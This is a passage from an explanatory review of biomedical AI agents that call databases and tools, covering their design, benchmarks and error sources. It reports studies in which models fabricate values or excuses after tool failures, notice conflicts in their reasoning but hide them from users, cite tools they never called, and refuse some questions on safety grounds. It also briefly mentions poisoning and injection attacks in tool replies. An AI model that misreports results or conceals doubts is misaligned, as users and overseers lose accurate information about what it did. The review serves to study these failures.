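- **Keyword search** looks for words that the request shares with a tool's description, and gives extra weight to matches in the tool's name. It is fast but can miss a tool whose description uses different words.
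- **Embedding search** picks the descriptions closest in meaning to the request, using vectors as GeneAgent's similarity score does. The developers trained the embedding model on artificial requests paired with tool descriptions.
- **Language-model search** gives a model the request and a set of candidate descriptions. It can work out that a vague request needs several tools in sequence, but the candidates still have to fit in the model's input.

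A shortlist can contain tools that are easy to confuse. *TxAgent* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), from the same Harvard group, gives the example of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy who needs a drug that is not a steroid. The agent found Duvyzat and called `get_drug_name_by_pediatric_use` to check whether children could take it. Because that call returned nothing relevant, the agent searched for tools again and found `get_pediatric_use_by_drug_name`, which confirmed that the drug is suitable for children over six. The two names contain exactly the same words, so a keyword search could hardly distinguish them.

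### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. Without a common standard, developers who want to connect five AI applications to ten databases may need to write 50 separate connections. With MCP, they need one client for each application and one server for each database, or 15 programs in all.

The protocol standardises how a server lists its tools, how an application sends a call and how the result comes back. Applications such as Claude's desktop app can connect to ToolUniverse through MCP, and developers can add all the tools on another MCP server to ToolUniverse by supplying that server's address.

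MCP does not make the data correct or help the model choose well. If the model chose "goat" instead of "capra_hircus", MCP would still send it to Ensembl, and it would also deliver outdated records. Someone still has to test the tools. Shanghua Gao and colleagues run each new ToolUniverse tool on sample inputs and then have an expert review it. For official sources, such as the databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the reviewer checks only that the tool returns the same records as the source. This is sensible, but it does not catch mistakes in the original records.

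### BioTool: training a small model to make the calls

BioTool, released in May 2026, is a set of 7,040 questions, each paired with a tool call that retrieves relevant data. Xin Gao and colleagues, mostly at the University of California San Diego, built it to train models. It covers 34 tools from NCBI, Ensembl and the protein database UniProt, with 124 functions in total. The NCBI tools are BLAST and four parts of E-utilities. The Ensembl and UniProt tools cover topics such as protein families, diseases, genetic variants and comparisons between species.

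The researchers started with the calls and worked backwards to the questions:

1. They chose the tools by hand, collected the official documentation, and picked realistic values such as gene symbols and protein codes.
2. A program combined these values at random into calls and ran them. It discarded calls that failed, returned nothing or closely resembled others.
3. OpenAI's o3 summarised each result in ordinary language and wrote questions that a researcher might ask to get it.
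4. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked that the result contained at least one fact that helped to answer the question.
5. People with at least college-level training in bioinformatics removed poor questions and corrected the wording and terminology of the rest.

This method ensures that every question has a working call. But it also means that the models never practise what to do when a database has no answer, and that every question needs only one call. The check in step 4 accepts partial answers, so a "correct" call may not retrieve everything the user asked for.

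The researchers trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,408 questions held back from training. The commercial models received instructions in the prompt but no training. The table gives three measures of call correctness: the share of calls that returned usable data, the share whose result exactly matched the reference result, and the average similarity to the reference result, on a scale of 0 to 100.

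| Model | Call worked | Identical result | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.4% | 3.5% | 55.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.2% | 7.1% | 79.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.4% | 6.5% | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 73.3% | 3.6% | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 97.8% | 42.4% | 93.6 |

Training clearly helped, and the smallest of the four models did best. The figures for identical results are low partly because the reference calls follow conventions that the questions don't state. In the goat example, the question asked only for "strong" linkage, and the reference call and the trained model used different measures of it. Scoring by similarity is more forgiving, perhaps too forgiving, because two gene records in the same format can look alike even if they describe different genes.

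GPT-5.1 did badly because only 16.6% of its NCBI calls worked, compared with 97.9% of its UniProt calls. Across the whole test, nearly all its failed calls included an input that the reference call did not have. An agent could read the error message and try again, but BioTool scores a single call.

In a separate test, GPT-5.1 answered the same questions with and without data from the tools, and two people with college-level training in bioinformatics compared the answers. When the trained Qwen3-4B made the calls, they preferred the answer with data in 75.3% of cases and the answer without it in 6.3%. They judged both answers good in 7.2% of cases and both bad in 11.2%. With the reference calls, they preferred the answer with data in 90.3% of cases.

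The paper's summary describes these results as 69% and 88.4% higher answer quality. Those figures are the differences between the two versions' shares of wins, with ties split equally, so they do not mean that answers were 69% more accurate. The comparison was also uneven because the researchers told GPT-5.1 without tools to give its most plausible answer, rather than say it didn't know, when it could not know the exact details. They told the version with tools not to invent such details. The test shows that retrieved data makes answers more useful, but it cannot show how much the data reduces hallucination in a model that is free to say it doesn't know.

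### TxAgent and treatment questions

TxAgent answers questions about choosing drugs. In one example, a patient taking Prozac for depression wanted to add Xolremdi, a drug for a rare immune disorder. TxAgent looked up Xolremdi and found that patients should not combine it with drugs that the body clears using the enzyme CYP2D6. It then looked up Prozac's interactions, found that Prozac is one of those drugs, and advised against taking both.

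The agent is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with access to the 211 tools in an earlier, smaller ToolUniverse. Most of the tools query FDA drug labels or Open Targets, a database that links diseases, genes and drugs. At each step, the model writes down what information it needs, searches for a suitable tool, calls it and reads the result. It continues until it can answer.

Teaching it this routine took 85,340 worked solutions, too many for people to write, so Shanghua Gao and colleagues had other language models write them using the real tools. One model solved each question step by step while another, which could see the correct answer, gave it hints. A final check removed solutions with invented facts or repetitive steps.

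The team built TxAgent's two main tests around drugs that the FDA approved in 2024, which they had left out of the training data. DrugPC has 3,168 questions about topics such as doses and warnings, and TreatmentPC has 456 patient cases. When the models answered without seeing the options, TxAgent scored 92.1% on DrugPC and 75.0% on TreatmentPC. GPT-4o, without tools, scored 66.3% and 61.4%.

Those gaps mostly show the value of access to drug labels, because the questions come from FDA documents that TxAgent can look up, and the drugs were too new for GPT-4o to know much about them. A better test of the tools kept TxAgent the same but replaced each tool's reply with one made up by a language model. On the multiple-choice version of DrugPC, accuracy dropped from 93.8% to 72.7% when GPT-4o wrote the replies and to 68.7% when Llama did.

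Two other models built on Llama 3.1 8B, ToolACE and WattTool, had general training in function calling and access to all 211 tools, but gave no valid answer to more than half of the DrugPC questions. They often picked the wrong tool or repeated the same call until they ran out of steps.

### ATHENA-R1: adding reinforcement learning

The group's next system, ATHENA-R1, is based on Qwen3-8B and has 212 tools. Gao, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe*, first trained it on worked solutions, as with TxAgent, and then used reinforcement learning. The model attempted questions with the live tools, and a program scored each attempt on whether it answered correctly, gathered evidence, based tool inputs on known information and avoided repetition. Training then made higher-scoring attempts more likely.

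Qwen3-8B scored 39.2% on TreatmentPC before training, 66.5% after learning from the worked solutions and 74.8% after reinforcement learning. The paper's headline score of 82.9% is higher because GPT-5 matched the model's free-text answers to the multiple-choice options. ATHENA-R1 did its own matching for the 74.8%.

TxAgent had also matched its own answers when it scored 75.0% on this test. By that method, the newer system was no better than the older one, so the apparent rise from 75.0% to 82.9% is little evidence of progress. The comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is useless, because the two systems started from different models.

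GPT-5 scored 72.2% without tools. When tools were optional, it used them in only 1% of cases and scored 66.9%. When it had to use a tool every time, it scored 70.2%. Shanghua Gao and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn to reason with tool results. GPT-5 clearly used the tools poorly, but bad tool calls cannot explain the drop to 66.9%, because it called tools in only about five cases and got about 24 fewer answers right. The extra instructions may have distracted it, or some of the drop may be chance.

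### Biomni: writing a program instead of a call

Biomni is a general agent for biomedical research that works mostly by writing code. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose its tools by having a language model read the 100 most recent papers in each of 25 subject areas on bioRxiv, a site for biology preprints, and list the software and databases used in them. Experts checked the tools before adding them. The first version had 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

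When a user asks a question, Biomni selects the resources that seem relevant, writes a plan, and then writes and runs a program for each step. It revises the plan as results come in. A program can repeat a lookup for 500 genes or combine two tables, which would otherwise take many separate function calls. According to *A Research Agent for All Biology*, a second copy of the language model checks each intermediate result and triggers a repeat if the first copy seems to have made something up.

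Biomni has one function for each database with a web API, such as the variant database ClinVar. Each function takes a request in ordinary language and uses a language model to translate it into a formal query. This avoids hundreds of definitions, but it adds another place where a model can make a mistake.

The main tests of Biomni came from LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions for biologists. On questions that require database lookups (DbQA), Biomni scored 74.4%, about the same as human experts at 74.7%, while a simpler coding agent scored 40.8%. On questions about DNA and protein sequences (SeqQA), Biomni scored 81.9% and the experts 78.8%. The researchers had used 45 other LAB-Bench questions to improve the tool connections, so the type of question was familiar. On 52 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, Biomni scored 17.3%, or about nine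 right answers, compared with about three for its underlying model without tools.

They also tested a version of Biomni that called tools one at a time in a ReAct loop. Across eight research tasks, such as diagnosing rare diseases, the version that wrote code did 20.4% better on average, in relative terms.

*Science* published the final paper in July 2026. Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 labs use a prototype, which shows demand but not accuracy. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, Biomni can produce plausible but wrong results, and its developers stress that a scientist has to check them.

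### Examples, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

These systems used different methods to teach models to use tools. GeneGPT put examples in the prompt, which requires no training and works with proprietary models that users cannot modify. A developer can change the examples in minutes when an API changes. But examples take up space in the prompt, and a prompt that works well with one model can fail with another.

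"Skills" extend this method to larger collections. A skill is a text file that explains how to do a task, which tools to call and how to present the result. The agent can load the file when a task requires it. *Vibe Medicine* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 1,000 medical skills, and ToolUniverse has more than 130 for research.

Fine-tuning, the method used for BioTool, changes the model itself. It is good at teaching conventions that a definition may not explain, such as Ensembl's name for goats, and it needs little data. A tenth of BioTool's training set, or about 560 examples, produced three-quarters of the improvement in similarity. But much of what the model learns is specific to the APIs it was trained on. On functions that Xin Gao and colleagues had left out of its training, Qwen3-4B scored 84.1 for similarity, compared with 83.5 for GPT-5.1-Codex,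 a commercial coding model, and slightly more of the commercial model's calls worked.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model when to look for more evidence, because it rewards whole attempts and does not need a worked solution for each question. It needs working tools during training and a reliable automatic score, since a badly designed score could teach the model to make unnecessary calls. For ATHENA-R1, fine-tuning added 27.3 percentage points and reinforcement learning then added another 8.3, though the fine-tuning gain probably also includes the benefit of having tools at all.

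The studies used different models, tools and questions, so the methods cannot be ranked from their results. Fine-tuning a small model makes most sense for a laboratory that uses the same few APIs every day. For a large and changing collection of tools, definitions and skills are easier to keep up to date than a fine-tuned model.

### What AI companies offer

Anthropic and OpenAI now sell or give away connections like these. In October 2025, Anthropic announced several for Claude, including connections to PubMed, Benchling (a laboratory record system) and BioRender (a library of scientific illustrations). They run over MCP, according to Anthropic's help pages. Another connection, Anthropic's *Maven Bio*, gives Claude commercial data on drugs and trials and identifies "AZD6738" and "ceralasertib" as the same drug. In July 2026, Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Science, which combines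 PubMed with programming tools such as Jupyter and R, as Kartal Allen (2026) reports in *Anthropic debuts AI-driven pharma R&D tool, Claude Science*.

In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, and a free plugin that connects models to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools. Only eligible business customers can use GPT-Rosalind, but the plugin is open to anyone and works with OpenAI's ordinary models.

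OpenAI's published scores do not show whether these connections reduce false answers. The Decoder reports that GPT-Rosalind scored 0.751 on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, compared with 0.732 for GPT-5.4. Because these are two different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the databases. OpenAI's product page lists gains in "performance per token", which can rise when a model writes less, even if it makes just as many mistakes. A useful test would run one model with the connections on and off, and count wrong answers separately from abstentions.

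### General agents that write their own code

The ToolUniverse developers ran a test of this kind, although they counted abstentions as wrong answers. They used two general programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This Codex is a newer product than the model behind GeneGPT. Each agent answered 60 DbQA and 70 SeqQA questions from Biomni's test, with and without ToolUniverse.

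| Agent | DbQA | SeqQA |
|---|---|---|
| Biomni (published scores) | 74.4% | 81.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 56.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and ToolUniverse | 78.3% | 99.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 91.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 and ToolUniverse | 92.8% | 96.2% |

Codex beat Biomni on both sets without any biomedical tools, and Claude Code beat it on sequences. Claude Code's scores would probably have been higher if Opus 4.8 had not refused some questions on safety grounds. The table shows how quickly better general models can overtake a specialised agent, but not that Biomni's design is worse, because its scores date from 2025, when it ran on an older model.

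The tool collection still helped both agents, especially with database questions. Neither had special training to use it, so GPT-5's failure to benefit from the tools in the ATHENA-R1 study does not apply to newer agents in general. Codex improved by 11.7 percentage points on DbQA, or about seven questions out of 60. The collection's developers ran Codex three times in each condition and got similar results, but they were testing their own product.

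*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) also compared general and specialised agents, using 16 image-analysis tasks from published studies, such as segmenting cells or tracking bacteria in microscope images. It tested general coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, against Biomni and two agents built to operate image-analysis software. The agents handled routine two-dimensional images well, but on some tasks with three-dimensional images or time series none scored above 0.19 out of 1. Specialising in biology did not fix this, nor did a stronger model or more detailed instructions. These results are only indirect evidence about question answering, but the test was demanding because the agents had to choose the method, run it and produce measurements that matched the original study.

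Scores were also inconsistent, varying more between runs of the same agent than between different agents. Pan and colleagues had a model grade how sensibly each agent had worked, but these grades did not distinguish correct runs from incorrect ones.

The program around the model still matters, even if it isn't specific to biology. *BiomniBench* (2026) tested several models on 100 data-analysis tasks, each in four agent programs. Changing the program affected the scores more than moving from one model generation to the next. The agents usually based their claims on real sources, but they often chose unsuitable methods or misinterpreted the biology.

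## Errors that remain when the right tool is called

Better models and larger tool collections make an agent more likely to call the right tool. The answer can still be wrong if the agent enters the wrong arguments (the values in the call), the source lacks the correct fact, or the model misreports the result. All three problems occurred with GeneGPT. OpenBioLLM chose the wrong API only once but often entered the wrong arguments.

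### How small error rates add up

A lookup works only if all four stages do:

P(correct) = P(right tool) × P(right arguments) × P(correct source) × P(faithful reading)

Suppose the success rates of the stages are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97. Their product is 0.81, so about one answer in five is wrong even though no stage fails more than one time in ten. If a question needs two linked lookups, both have to succeed, and the overall success rate drops to about 0.66.

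The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a failure at one stage doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. Real errors often cluster, since an obscure gene may be missing from several databases and its records may be harder for a model to interpret. If the same 19% of questions failed at both lookups, both would succeed on 81% of questions, not 66%.

Checks and retries also break the assumption. Suppose the agent tries a second database whenever the first lacks the fact, and the second has it 90% of the time. The source rate rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and a single lookup succeeds 89% of the time. But if the second database copies its records from the first, the agent gains nothing. A retry can help when a server is busy but not when the record doesn't exist.

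Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested eight small open models, one of them in two modes, in a simulated patient-record system. The 255 tasks involved finding patient data and sometimes adding to the record. The researchers then introduced faults, such as an old result, another patient's data or a failed request. On tasks that the models had solved without faults, they failed in 32% to 68% of runs with faults. MedGuard, a software layer that rereads records, checks which patient they belong to and retries failed requests, raised success on these tasks by 14 to 47 percentage points.

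Simple retries could create duplicate entries. In 60 cases, the system saved a new entry but reported a timeout. An agent based on Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicates with automatic retries, five without them, and none with MedGuard. Lookups don't carry this risk, because reading a record twice does not change it.

MedGuard also caused errors. In another set of tasks, it cut Qwen3.5-9B's successes from 481 to 297 out of 732. It replaced detailed error messages with a generic one, and the agent kept repeating invalid requests, apparently because the new message didn't explain what was wrong with them.

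The benefit was also less clear for questions that required only reading. On 100 questions about hospital records, each tested with five faults, GPT-OSS-20B's correct answers rose from 133 to 187 out of 500 with the extra software. Telling the agent how to check its results, without the software, gave 175, which is too close to 187 to show that the software itself helped.

### When the tool returns false information

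Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested what models do when a tool returns false information. They ran real web searches for 418 general-knowledge questions and changed only the answer in the results. For example, the results for a question about the current German chancellor might name a former one. Across 14 models, 68.0% of final answers repeated the false information. The rate was still 56.4% on questions the model had answered correctly without a tool.

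On a subset of the questions, the stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still repeated plausible false answers about half the time. Obvious mistakes misled models less often, but the 14 models still accepted unrelated answers, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, in 12.6% of cases.

When the researchers also altered the output of programs that the models ran to solve arithmetic problems, the models reported the wrong number 35.5% of the time. In a comparison of six models, the rate was 40.2% when the number came from a tool and 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions differed in other ways too, but models can question a number that they would accept from a tool.

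Models sometimes express doubt about a tool's result in their reasoning but leave it out of their answer. When two Qwen models repeated a false result from the code tool, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases. Across all the models' false answers from search and code, only 4.2% included a warning to the user. An instruction to verify conflicting results reduced the six models' rate of false answers from 40.2% to 30.4% with code and from 75.4% to 70.0% with search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right.

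It is difficult for a model to reject wrong tool results without also rejecting right ones. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tested whether five small models could do both, using 542 factual questions. They recorded each model's answer from memory, then supplied a tool result that they knew to be right or wrong. The questions were not biomedical, and for a rare SNP, accepting the tool's answer is usually sensible.

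When the tool was right and their memory was wrong, the four models trained to follow instructions switched to the tool's answer in 86% to 93% of cases. When their memory was right and the tool was wrong, they kept the correct answer in only 7% to 17% of cases. When both were wrong, they usually repeated the tool's answer instead of abstaining.

Further training could make a model less likely to use correct tool results. After fine-tuning, Mistral 7B kept 53.4% of its correct answers from memory, up from 10.9%, but its use of correct tool results fell from 86.0% to 57.9%. It also abstained after only 16.2% of tool errors, down from 73.9%.

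Text returned by a tool can also contain misleading instructions. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) tests this risk by inserting attacks into tool replies.

### When the information is out of date

A source that was once correct can still mislead a model. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed, 87 of them in medicine. For example, doctors were once advised to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even if the patient's heart still pumped well, but newer guidance has withdrawn or narrowed that advice.

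The researchers asked each question first without any documents, then with an outdated document that supported the old answer. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without documents, but got 74 of those wrong after seeing the outdated one. Across the whole test, outdated documents overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's when the prompt didn't tell the models to trust them. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

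Adding dates to the documents did not help much. For 50 of the changes, the researchers gave models the same old document but varied the stated date of the question, and the answers changed only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47.

A database can help by marking records that are no longer valid. NCBI does this for some gene records, such as the old MECL1 entry in GeneGPT's prompt.

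Model memory goes out of date as well. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) describes 512 medical questions whose answers changed over the years. Eight models did better on these questions with older knowledge than with newer. If the model and the source are both out of date, they may give the same wrong answer, and the user then sees no conflict that would reveal the mistake.

### When memory replaces a correct result

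In the opposite error, an agent looks up a fact but then answers from memory. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in five fields, including 200 tasks in medicine. Of the 1,000 tasks, 750 required a tool that returned a different value from the one a model was likely to remember, so a correct answer had to use the tool's result.

Grok 4.3 did best, using the tool and its result properly in 86.3% of these tasks. Seventeen of the models skipped the call in 12% to 29% of cases but ignored a result in only 0.7% to 5.5%. Llama 3.1 8B ignored 30.4% of results, but it also called tools for 98% of the questions that didn't need one. These rates cover all five fields, so they are only a rough guide to medicine.

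GLM-4-9B, which was outside the main ranking, made no tool calls but sometimes named a tool as the source of its answer, much as GPT-4.1 did with BLAST.

In both Soni's test and Yang and colleagues' test, the tool returns an artificial value that conflicts with what the model may remember. Soni counts following the tool as correct, but Yang and colleagues count it as an error, so a model that follows every tool result would do well on Soni's test and badly on theirs. Reporting the disagreement would be more useful to a person who has to decide what to trust. Varlamov and colleagues had 100 conflicts judged by two people who did not know which source was right, and the judges generally preferred answers that reported the disagreement.

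### Empty results and failed services

Models are much better at admitting that a tool has failed when the failure is stated in the tool's reply. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could get only from a tool, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin level. The patients and other details were fictional, so the model could not answer from memory. The researchers made every tool call return something unusable.

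An answer counted as dishonest if it gave, without a warning, a value that the tool's reply did not support, or if it gave a made-up excuse for not providing a value. The table covers 688 questions, 86 for each type of failure. The prompt instructed the model to base its answer on the value returned.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| "OK", with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
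| "OK", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", without the required field | 14.0% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An error message for a server failure | 0.0% |
| An error message for a timeout | 0.0% |

The high rate for redacted values needs careful interpretation, because an answer such as "The haemoglobin level is [REDACTED]" counts as dishonest but is far less dangerous than a made-up number. The large difference between "OK" and an error message still suggests a simple remedy. Telling the model to write whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% overall.

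*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on longer tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, in 2,100 runs with deliberate faults. In 17.3% of runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. The rate was 38.3% when the tool returned only part of the data. When the system denied access to a file, the rate was 15.3%, and in 78.1% of runs the agent failed without giving a false answer.

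The two studies used different kinds of incomplete reply, so this result may not conflict with the low rate for cut-off replies in the other study. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply before the requested value, so the gap was easy to see. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to add up a company's revenue but received only half the rows. It added them correctly and presented the result, $32,000, as the total, when the true total was $48,750. An agent could make the same mistake by counting only the first 20 variants of a gene when the database holds many more.

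A separate checker reduced these errors but did not remove them. It used code to compare the answer with the tool results and a stronger language model to spot other problems. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and false ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version used the language model alone and rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. In the revenue example, recomputing the total from the rows received would not have caught the mistake, because $32,000 was the right total for those rows.

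Another problem is that search tools usually return something even when nothing in the index answers the question. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports that the wording of a search tool's refusal affects whether agents abstain.

### When database entries disagree

Sometimes the source holds several answers. ClinVar collects classifications of genetic variants, which laboratories and expert groups submit and which range from benign to pathogenic (disease-causing). Laboratories may disagree because they weighed the evidence differently or examined it years apart. If one calls a variant pathogenic and another calls its significance uncertain, ClinVar may label the classifications as conflicting.

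An agent that reads only the first ClinVar submission could answer "pathogenic" and match that record faithfully, but the user would not learn that other submissions disagree. A majority vote would also be unreliable, because ClinVar gives an expert panel's review precedence over individual laboratories' submissions. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of when agents should decline to act, clearly reporting conflicting evidence counts as a proper form of abstention. When ClinVar submissions conflict, a good answer would list each classification, who made it and when.

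The agent can do this only if the tool passes on the necessary details. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 biology resources that agents reach through ToolUniverse, looking for calls that appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or misleading information. In one case, ClinVar's own API returns a field showing which submissions contribute to the overall classification, but the ToolUniverse tool dropped that field. An agent could therefore see an old laboratory submission next to an expert review without knowing which of them counted.

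The researchers confirmed 91 such failures in 198 test cases. They attributed 52 to the databases' APIs and 25 to the ToolUniverse code that connects to them. The test cases came from suspected problems, so the 46% failure rate does not apply to ordinary calls. The audit does not show how often the missing ClinVar field leads to a wrong answer. The agent usually reported obvious failures, such as an unavailable API, but often did not mention that results might be incomplete.

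### Questions without a settled answer

Even a perfect database could not answer every question, because some are still open. Jeong's OpenBioRQ, released in June 2026, contains 12,553 open questions from papers, clinical trial registries and lists of research priorities. One is whether treatments that target the glymphatic system, the brain's waste-clearance pathway, could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease.

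There is no correct answer to compare with, so a model writes a checklist for each question in advance. For the Alzheimer's question, a good answer has to mention certain drugs and a mechanism, cite real evidence, and acknowledge that no such treatment has entered trials for the disease. It must not claim that the treatments work or invent results. Each item has a weight w from 1 to 3, and a judge model gives it a mark v of 1, 0.5 or 0:

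score = Σ(w × v) / Σw

An agent needs a score of only 0.5 to pass, so it can pass without making clear how much remains unknown. The Alzheimer's checklist, for example, has seven items with a total weight of 18. An answer that mentioned the drugs and mechanism and avoided both false claims would earn 10 of the 18 points and pass, even if it cited nothing and acknowledged no uncertainty.

Agents varied widely in how often they used no tools. On 525 questions from research agendas, GLM-5.1 answered or declined without using any tool in 65% of cases, DeepSeek-V4 in 62% and Qwen3.6 in 22%. An agent that declines straight away provides none of the evidence that the checklist requires.

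Blocking the tools made little difference even to GPT-5.5, which did not tend to abandon them. It passed 59.6% of the 423 hardest questions with tools and 55.6% without, a difference within the margin of error. This is consistent with the large gains on GeneTuring, where one record usually contains the answer. Open questions require an agent to weigh incomplete evidence, even when it has access to more papers.

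Even the model-written reference answers had unreliable citations. Nearly all the PubMed IDs in them were real, but in a sample of about 360 citations, roughly 74% of the papers did not support the claim they were cited for. Jeong therefore used these answers only as background when creating the checklists.

### Do people notice the errors?

Readers can check an answer against its sources, but there is little direct evidence here that they catch the mistakes. Jeong had people without medical expertise check some of the agents' citations, and these people flagged fewer unsupported claims than the judge models did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the people and models agreed at 0.29 in one comparison and 0.51 in another, while the two judge models agreed with each other at 0.755. The people may have missed errors, or the models may have been too strict, and only an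 expert review could settle which.

Experts can examine sourced answers in detail when that is their task. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), 18 medical experts judged the retrieved passages, the choice of evidence and the final answer separately, so a bad answer could be traced to an earlier failure. In Feng and colleagues' comparison of clinical chatbots, doctors who saw citations gave similar ratings to those who did not. This suggests the citations had little effect on their overall judgement but does not show whether they overlooked errors.

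All these people knew that they were evaluating AI answers. A doctor with a patient waiting has less time to open the sources, and Singh and colleagues warn that people can come to trust a system too much when it seems reliable. Opening the source also doesn't reveal some errors, such as when an answer accurately repeats an outdated guideline.

### Can tool logs trace the errors?

One argument for tool use is that it leaves a log of each call and its result, unlike an answer from memory, so a developer can find where an answer went wrong. This works well for some errors, such as when an agent searched the gene database instead of OMIM, or received PSMB10 and answered something else. If the developer can see the model's reasoning, they may also find that the model noticed a conflict and did not mention it to the user.

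*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) reran all 11,007 calls that agents had made to a chemistry simulator and searched every result the agents had received. When long results arrived through files instead of directly in the input, agents computed the right value about as often but gave it as their answer less often. Detailed logs revealed this difference, whereas scores alone would not have shown whether the calculation or the reading had failed.

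Logs are less useful for errors in the source. If a ToolUniverse tool drops a ClinVar field before the agent sees the result, a log of the agent's input will not contain that field, so the developer also needs the original API response. Zhan and colleagues could not diagnose their timeouts from the error message, which was the same whether or not the system had saved the entry. They had to check the patient record.

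Finding an error also requires a reference to compare the log with. Zhong and colleagues had the correct value for every field, so they could divide their calculator system's 146 errors into 80 from reading the note and 66 from the generated calculator. A hospital has no set of correct values for a new patient, so someone would have to check the logged values against the note.

People and models may also interpret the same log differently. Kaynar and colleagues asked two language models to identify what had gone wrong in 216 runs, using categories such as repeated retries or drifting from the goal. The models chose the same category for only 67% of runs, but they agreed on 94% when they compared the final answer with the known correct one.

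Rerunning a logged call can help only if the tool still behaves the same way. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into a calculator's results and recorded both the true and the altered values. Replaying the calls reproduced every result across 10,881 runs because the researchers controlled the tool. Public databases, however, change as curators update them. If a laboratory revises its classification in ClinVar, the same call may later return a different result, so the log has to store the original reply and its date.
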